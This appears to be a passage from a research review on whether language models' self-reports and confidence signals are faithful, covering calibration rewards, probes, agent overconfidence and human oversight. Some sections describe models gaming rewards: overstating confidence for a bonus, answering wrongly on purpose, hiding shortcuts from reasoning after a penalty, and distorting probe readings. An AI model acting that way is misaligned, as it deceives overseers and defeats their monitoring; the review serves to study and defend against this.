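Stated confidence has the same weakness. It may depend on how plausible an answer looks or how ready the model is to commit to it, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests it rose after irrelevant praise. To test whether stated confidence specifically tracks uncertainty, researchers could change a model's estimate of the answer and, separately, its fluency, familiarity with the subject or inclination to agree. A specific report would change with the estimate and change little with the other factors.

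### What asking does to the state

Asking about a state can change it. For example, someone who is asked how anxious they feel may become more anxious. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, looked for a similar effect in language models. They studied four affective states, which they call wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity, but did not study confidence.

The researchers ran 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models, which had 1 to 27 billion parameters, and used another model to play the user. They built a probe for each state by comparing the activations behind replies written in opposite roles, such as sad and happy. After every reply, they asked the model to rate itself from 0 to 9, then removed the question and the rating before the conversation continued. They took one probe reading over the reply before the question and another at the token where the model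 began its rating.

The question shifted the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the reading at the same point when the conversation continued without it. Among the combinations of model and state with a clear positive link between ratings and readings, the reading after the question explained 13.6% of the variation in ratings, while the reading before it explained only 2.0%.

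A neutral question about the length of the previous reply shifted the probe's reading just as far, so the shift was not a reaction to being asked about feelings. A model about to write a single digit may have different activations from one about to write a paragraph. The later reading also comes from the same computation that produces the rating, as Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge, so the probe may partly detect the number the model is about to give.

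Steering along a probe's direction moved the rating the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations, which suggests that the states did influence the ratings. But the ratings weren't specific, since a rating was more closely linked to the probe for its own state than to any of the other three probes in only 9 of the 32 combinations. The models also rated themselves similarly to how they rated the user. Larger models' ratings were no more closely linked to the earlier state and matched the probes no better.

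In a language model of this kind, a question leaves the activations at earlier tokens unchanged, whereas a question that changes a person's mood replaces the earlier mood. The risk is that the model computes its rating from activations the question produced instead of from the earlier ones.

There is direct evidence, at least in Gemma, that asking for a confidence rating has only a limited effect on the state being reported. The activations that Kumaran and colleagues swapped came before the request for a rating. In Zhang and colleagues' instruction-tuned models, asking for confidence barely changed the answer probabilities. A request that comes before the answer can still affect both the answer and the model's evaluation of it.

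### Reports that nobody can mark

Researchers can test a model's stated confidence by checking whether its answers are right, but they have no such check for a self-report like "I enjoyed that conversation". If a model states 90% confidence in each of 1,000 answers and only 600 are right, researchers can see the error and correct for it.

Perez and Long consider current models' reports of feelings worthless as evidence, since a model can learn them from human writing or from people's preferences between replies. They propose training a model on many questions about itself with known answers, including how likely it is to get a question right. They hope it will learn to base its answers on its own states, including on questions about pain or desire, whose answers aren't known. They would also check whether its reports are consistent across contexts and between similar models, and whether the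 reports depend on plausible internal states.

Whether the plan works depends on what the training teaches. Xiao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the past successes and failures of eight models. Its accuracy in predicting whether their answers were correct was about two percentage points higher, on average, than that of predictors each trained on a single model. Good confidence can therefore come from a general sense of which questions models tend to get wrong and which answers tend to be wrong, and this would not help a model report a feeling. In Binder and colleagues' experiments, models that had learned to predict their own short replies did not consistently improve on tests of self-knowledge that were less similar to that task.

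Unreliable stated confidence doesn't prove that a model's other reports about itself are unreliable. Binder and colleagues point out that whether an answer is right depends on facts the model may not have. A model could be unable to tell when it is wrong about geography and still report accurately which of two tasks it tends to choose.

Preferences are an intermediate case, because a model's choices provide a partial check on what it says it prefers. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3 32B to choose for invented characters, such as a Gregor Samsa who gives randomly generated weights to the noise, price and other features of washing machines. The model couldn't have guessed these weights. The training contained only choices, and afterward they asked the model how much each feature mattered. Early in training, the weights implied by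 its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but at only 0.25 with the weights it stated. Later in training, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller Qwen models learned to choose well but never learned to describe their choices accurately.

The researchers tested whether the accurate reports came from the preferences themselves by measuring which parts of the added training mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. The two overlapped more in models that reported accurately (average similarity 0.34) than in the others (0.08). A test like this could in principle be useful where nobody can check the report, but so far it has worked only on preferences that researchers trained into the models.

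With feelings, researchers can create a state and see whether the model reports it, but they can't confirm that the state feels like anything to the model. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting a "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour and could still be detected at the point where its answer formed. The model reported the state no more often than in matched control conditions, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points, even when it was asked while the state was present. After training, it could name the state without error. But the researchers chose the word "pain", so learning to apply it correctly doesn't show that the model feels pain.

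## Whether the signals hold up under training and in long tasks

The obvious way to fix badly calibrated confidence ratings is to train the model to give better ones. Miao and Ungar's steering corrects the rating while the model runs, whereas training changes the model itself. Training can also change what the rating means, because the model learns whatever is rewarded, and it can get the reward without reporting an internal state.

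### The incentive in a squared-error reward

Many reasoning models learn from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward doesn't penalize wild guesses, whatever confidence the model states. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) therefore subtracts from the reward the squared gap between the stated confidence *q* and the outcome *z* (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The Brier score is the average of this squared gap.

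$$R = z - (q-z)^2$$

A right answer earns 2*q* − *q*², and a wrong one loses *q*². If the chance of being right is *p*, the average reward is

$$p(2q-q^2) - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when *q* = *p*, so the model scores highest on average by stating the probability that it is right. Its average score is then *p*², which rises with *p*, so giving the most probable answer also raises the score.

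Not every reward has this second property. With the squared penalty alone, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence and receive no penalty. A logarithmic penalty can also favor deliberate errors, even when a right answer earns a point. A model that is right half the time and states 50% confidence would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would score 0. The model would score higher by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its chance of being right was below about 65%.

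The squared-error formula doesn't refer to the model's internal state. Suppose a model gets 90% of history questions right and 50% of chemistry questions. If it states 90% confidence for every history answer and 50% for every chemistry answer, it is perfectly calibrated without examining individual answers. The reward does give it some incentive to distinguish between answers within a subject. If an internal signal splits the chemistry answers into a half that are right 80% of the time and a half that are right 20% of the time, using it raises the average reward on chemistry from 0.25 to 0.34. But a cue in the wording of the questions that made the same split would raise the reward by the same amount.

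The reward can favor an unfaithful report. If the model's internal estimate for a set of answers is 90% but only 70% of them are correct, reporting 90% earns an average reward of 0.45, while stating 70% earns 0.49. Training might correct the internal estimate, or it might leave the estimate unchanged and teach the model to state a different number. The calibration score would be the same in both cases.

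The paper *Position* (2026) proposes scoring a model's stated confidence against its success rate over repeated attempts at the same question, and treats confidence that scores well as a faithful summary of future behaviour. The success rate is less noisy than a single outcome, but a model could also match it by being good at judging how hard questions are.

### What calibration training changed

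Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. They had removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed to answer each question. For comparison, they also trained the same model on right answers alone. They then tested both versions on six other question sets.

| Training reward | Questions | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
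| Right answers only | Same type | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| With squared penalty | Same type | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Right answers only | Six other sets | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| With squared penalty | Six other sets | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Accuracy barely fell, and the calibration error on familiar questions dropped almost to zero. Most of that improvement came from lowering the average stated confidence. The Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but stating 62% confidence in every answer would have brought it to about 0.235.

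Anyone reading the prompt could also notice the missing paragraphs. When the researchers trained a separate classifier to judge the question and the finished solution, it reached an AUROC of 0.66 on the same type of question, close to the model's own 0.69. On the other six sets, the classifier fell to 0.58 while the model's stated confidence stayed at 0.68. This is the study's strongest hint that the stated confidence reflects information unavailable to someone who sees only the question and solution, but it isn't conclusive, because the trained model also writes an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Leaving the analysis out raised calibration error from 0.03 to 0.09 on familiar questions and from 0.21 to 0.26 elsewhere, so the analysis helps but accounts for a small part of the gain. In a second experiment, on maths, the classifier clearly outperformed the model on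 familiar problems (0.78 against 0.67).

On unfamiliar questions, the trained model still gave high confidence to contradictory answers. When it gave different answers to the same question across samples, its confidence in those answers often added up to more than 100%.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used a reward that looks different but is algebraically the same. Calibration error on factual questions fell from 0.383 to 0.049. The Brier score fell to 0.166, well below the 0.23 that stating the same confidence every time would have scored, so the model learned to separate right answers from wrong ones. Because its activations stayed similar through training, Guo and colleagues infer that training sharpened a confidence signal the model already had. That is plausible, but the earlier signal could just as well represent how hard a question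 looks.

### Numbers the model never tries

Reinforcement learning strengthens outputs that earn more than average, so it teaches a model little about outputs it rarely produces. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, show why this matters for confidence. Before any such training, three models stated a confidence below 50% on fewer than 5% of their answers, and wrong answers got high numbers too. If the model states number *i* with probability $\pi_i$, the push on that number's logit is

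$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $u_i$ is the average reward for stating it and *J* is the average over all the numbers the model states. For the same advantage in reward, a number that the model tries once in 1,000 answers gets a hundredth of the push of one that it tries once in ten.

The researchers then trained Qwen3 8B with Damani and colleagues' reward. Calibration error fell during training but AUROC did not rise, which suggests that the model was moving between a few frequently used confidence values until its average confidence matched its accuracy. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. The paper's final results are somewhat more favourable to the reward. Averaged over the maths test sets, AUROC was 0.82 after training, compared with 0.72 for the original model.

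To fix this, they first use ordinary fine-tuning on examples that cover the whole confidence scale. They take 50 attempts at each question and set each attempt's target confidence halfway between the overall success rate on that question and the attempt's own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If a model solves a problem 60% of the time, its right solutions get a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%, which still average 60%. After this preparation, training with the reward reduced calibration error to 0.086 on maths, compared with 0.145 without the preparation, and to 0.182 on eight sets of general questions, compared with 0.312.

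When the researchers used the fine-tuning without the reward, it cut calibration error on the general questions from 0.469 to 0.255 but also lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. The model had learned to state lower confidence in an unfamiliar subject, but its stated confidence had become worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Training on repeated answers

A developer who wants faithfulness can instead train the model to match the spread of its own answers, which doesn't require knowing the correct ones. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, sampled ten responses to each of about 5,700 questions and, for each response, measured how often the others contradicted it. They then added a matching hedge to the response, such as "possible" for 40 to 55% confidence and "very likely" for 80 to 90%, and fine-tuned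 the model on the results.

Training raised the faithfulness score (cMFG) of OLMo 2 13B, an open model, from 0.52 to 0.78. Prompting the model to hedge gave 0.58. On two other sets of factual questions, the trained model scored 0.76 and 0.77. Accuracy fell by between 0.5 and 3.6 percentage points. Hedging every answer equally could score almost as high on cMFG, but the trained model varies its wording, at least in the paper's examples. It says Woody Allen is "very likely" the director of *Anything Else* and calls its answer about a more obscure film "unlikely".

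In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence that summarises ten attempts at a question. Before training, the model gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of test questions, with an AUROC of 0.554. To avoid teaching it falsehoods, he pre-registered a plan to train only on questions where its most common answer was right. That left 1,107 of 2,000 questions, nearly all with a target confidence of 95%. The model learned to say 95%, its AUROC fell to 0.509, and Cacioli stopped the study, as his own rules required.

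Cacioli then put the excluded questions back, as an exploratory test. AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at chance. But the trained model used only two confidence values. It stated 5% on 494 questions and was right on 22% of them, and it stated 95% on 498 and was right on 77%. It also lost 7.5 points of accuracy, almost the same as the registered version, so excluding the questions hadn't protected accuracy either. A probe on the original model's activations had already reached an AUROC of 0.837 without changing any of the model's answers.

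Cacioli describes the training target as agreement across samples, but he calculated it from the number of correct answers in ten, so an overseer who doesn't know the answers can't compute it. Ten identical wrong answers got a target of 5%, where a measure of agreement would have given 95%. Counting correct answers also explains why the ten-sample signal had an AUROC of 0.999 in his test.

Such training carries over better to new subjects when it covers several subjects. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) trained confidence on exam questions, school maths and trivia together. In one set of its results, the area under the curve rose from 0.67 to 0.75 on medical questions and from 0.59 to 0.68 on common misconceptions, neither of which was in the training, but only from 0.55 to 0.58 on legal questions. Training on a single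 subject hardly transferred, which suggests that the model had not learned to consult a general sense of its own reliability. Training on maths alone raised the area from 0.57 to 0.59 on exam questions and lowered it from 0.68 to 0.65 on trivia.

### How rewards bend a report

A calibration reward favours accurate confidence estimates, but a model can gain by exaggerating if another reward also depends on its stated confidence. Suppose a company automatically accepts answers with a stated confidence of 80% or more, and the model gets a training bonus for each accepted answer. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model says 60%. Claiming 80% earns 0.32 plus the bonus, so any bonus above 0.04 makes the exaggeration worthwhile. In general, overstating confidence by *x* reduces the average reward, before any bonus, by *x*², which is very little when *x* is small.

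Training rewards can also determine what a word means. Guo and colleagues trained a second model to write a marker of uncertainty in the middle of its reasoning. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without it and nothing with it. Using the marker therefore raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is below 57%. With other point values, the same marker would signal a different level of doubt, and a reader could not tell this from the text.

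The clearest warning comes from a Google training run that was not about confidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was small and fed into no production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause.

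Google measured reasoning text, so applying its findings to stated confidence is an inference. It seems reasonable because a model is writing about itself both when it admits a doubt and when it admits a shortcut. If people or automated graders mark down answers that express doubt, a model can raise its reward by expressing less doubt without improving its answers.

### From one step to a whole task

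An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for instance by searching files, running commands and reading the results. If each of 20 steps has a 95% chance of succeeding, and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

An agent can thus be well calibrated about every step and still fail at most of its tasks. Steps are rarely independent, though. If they always succeed or fail together, the chance is 95%, and if no two ever fail in the same attempt, it can be as low as zero. Step confidence alone doesn't determine which applies. For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation ρ,

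$$P(\text{both}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated household where a planning program could check every move. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave 49%, but 62% of attempts got through all 20 without a mistake because successes tended to cluster. Multiplying also ignores that real agents can recover from a bad step.

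They also asked agents at every step how likely the whole task was to succeed, and compared the answers with a predictor that used only the number of steps taken. On 300 questions that required looking up several facts, Qwen2.5 32B's stated probabilities separated successes from failures slightly better than the step count did (AUROC 0.59 against 0.56), but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Their calibration error was almost three times that of the step-count predictor. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same questions correctly but had a higher calibration error than Qwen (0.248 against 0.125). Its stated probabilities did separate successes from failures better than the step count did.

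The household tasks allowed up to 50 steps, and there the stated probability did badly:

| Model | Success rate | AUROC, stated | AUROC, step count | Gap, first ten steps | Gap, last ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 51% | 0.53 | 0.76 | −12 points | +42 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 0.29 | 0.77 | +30 points | +83 points |

The gap is the stated chance of success minus the actual success rate among attempts that had reached that point. Both models were most overconfident near the end, when an overseer has the last opportunity to step in. Llama's AUROC of 0.29 means higher confidence was associated with failure. Some of this may come from how the researchers pooled the data, since failing attempts last longer and contribute more of the late, overconfident readings. Comparing attempts at the same step would show how much.

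Qwen made its first mistake about a third of the way through, on average, and stated 86% confidence in that move. Only 10% of the attempts with a mistake succeeded.

Coding agents are also overconfident about their own work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three of the best models from early 2026 on 100 difficult programming tasks. A second copy of the same model then inspected each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct. The average estimate was 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, which solved 35% of the tasks correctly; 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 22%; and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 27%.

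In all three models, copies that saw only the task, before work began, separated successes from failures slightly better than copies that saw the result. With 100 tasks, the differences could easily be chance. If they are real, seeing a plausible-looking solution may raise a reviewer's confidence more than it helps the reviewer judge whether the solution is correct. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, this lowered every estimate by about the same amount, and an ordinary recalibration did far better, with an error of 0.01. For Claude and Gemini, the estimates fell further on failed work than on successful work, which would be a real improvement if it holds up in a larger sample.

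Claude's estimates of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 17% at three-quarters, and they fell both on tasks that succeeded and on tasks that failed. The household agents' estimates rose as they worked. Those agents judged their own progress, while Claude's estimates came from a separate copy that read the unfinished work, and an unfinished program may look worse to a reader than to its writer.

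An agent's confidence can also be low because the request was vague, so an overseer who sees only one low number can't tell whether to check the work or explain the task better. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, asked agents for two numbers, one for their confidence in their next action and one for how completely the user had specified the task. Half the tasks were deliberately incomplete. In the household setting, using two numbers instead of a single confidence number raised a combined score for asking clarifying questions at the right times by 73%.

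### How people read a model's confidence

Even a faithful report helps only if its reader understands it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The participants did not see the model's probabilities, and most lacked the expertise to judge the answers themselves. They overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

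The study's design partly explains the overestimate. The researchers chose questions to cover the models' confidence levels evenly, so the answers were right only 50 to 63% of the time, and people who expected ordinary performance would have guessed too high. The choice of questions can't explain the effect of length.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations at three lengths and three degrees of firmness. When the firmness matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were more accurate and better separated right answers from wrong ones. So people respond sensibly to informative hedges. But they also respond to length, and a model that learns from people's approval could learn to gain their trust by writing more.

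### Access, cost and distortion

The five signals differ in what an overseer needs to obtain them and in what can spoil them.

| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens | Preference training, remarks in the prompt, any reward tied to the number |
| Answer probability | Token probabilities | Almost none | Human-feedback training; reasoning that settles the answer first |
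| Agreement across samples | Text | About ten answers instead of one | Low temperature; errors that the model repeats |
| Abstention | Text | None, or one more reply | Wording of the option, caution, stated penalties |
| Probe | Activations and labelled examples | Training once, then almost none | New subjects; later changes to the model |

Drawing ten samples at each step of a 50-step task takes 500 calls to the model. Matsnev points out that most commercial interfaces hide token probabilities and activations. An outside company that runs an agent on such an interface may have little except stated confidence. The model's developer can also use the token probabilities and activations. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) reports that, in three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, activation probes were better than measures based on the generated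 text at predicting whether agents would complete programming and database tasks.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found a similar advantage in a model that forecasts events. Forecasts that the model stated with 93% confidence came true 70% of the time. The model's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for a probe, which could also give a reading before the model had settled on an answer.

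A probe reading is harder for a model to distort than a written statement, as long as nobody trains the model against the probe. If developers rewarded a model for a reassuring probe reading, training could change the activations that the probe reads without correcting the model's errors, much as Google's penalty changed what the model wrote. A reward for agreement among a model's answers is even easier to exploit, because the model can get perfect agreement by repeating one wrong answer.

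None of these signals separates right answers from wrong ones well enough to replace checking. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* reviews results on factual questions and finds AUROCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, whatever the method. In its example, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also mean withholding more than half of its correct ones.
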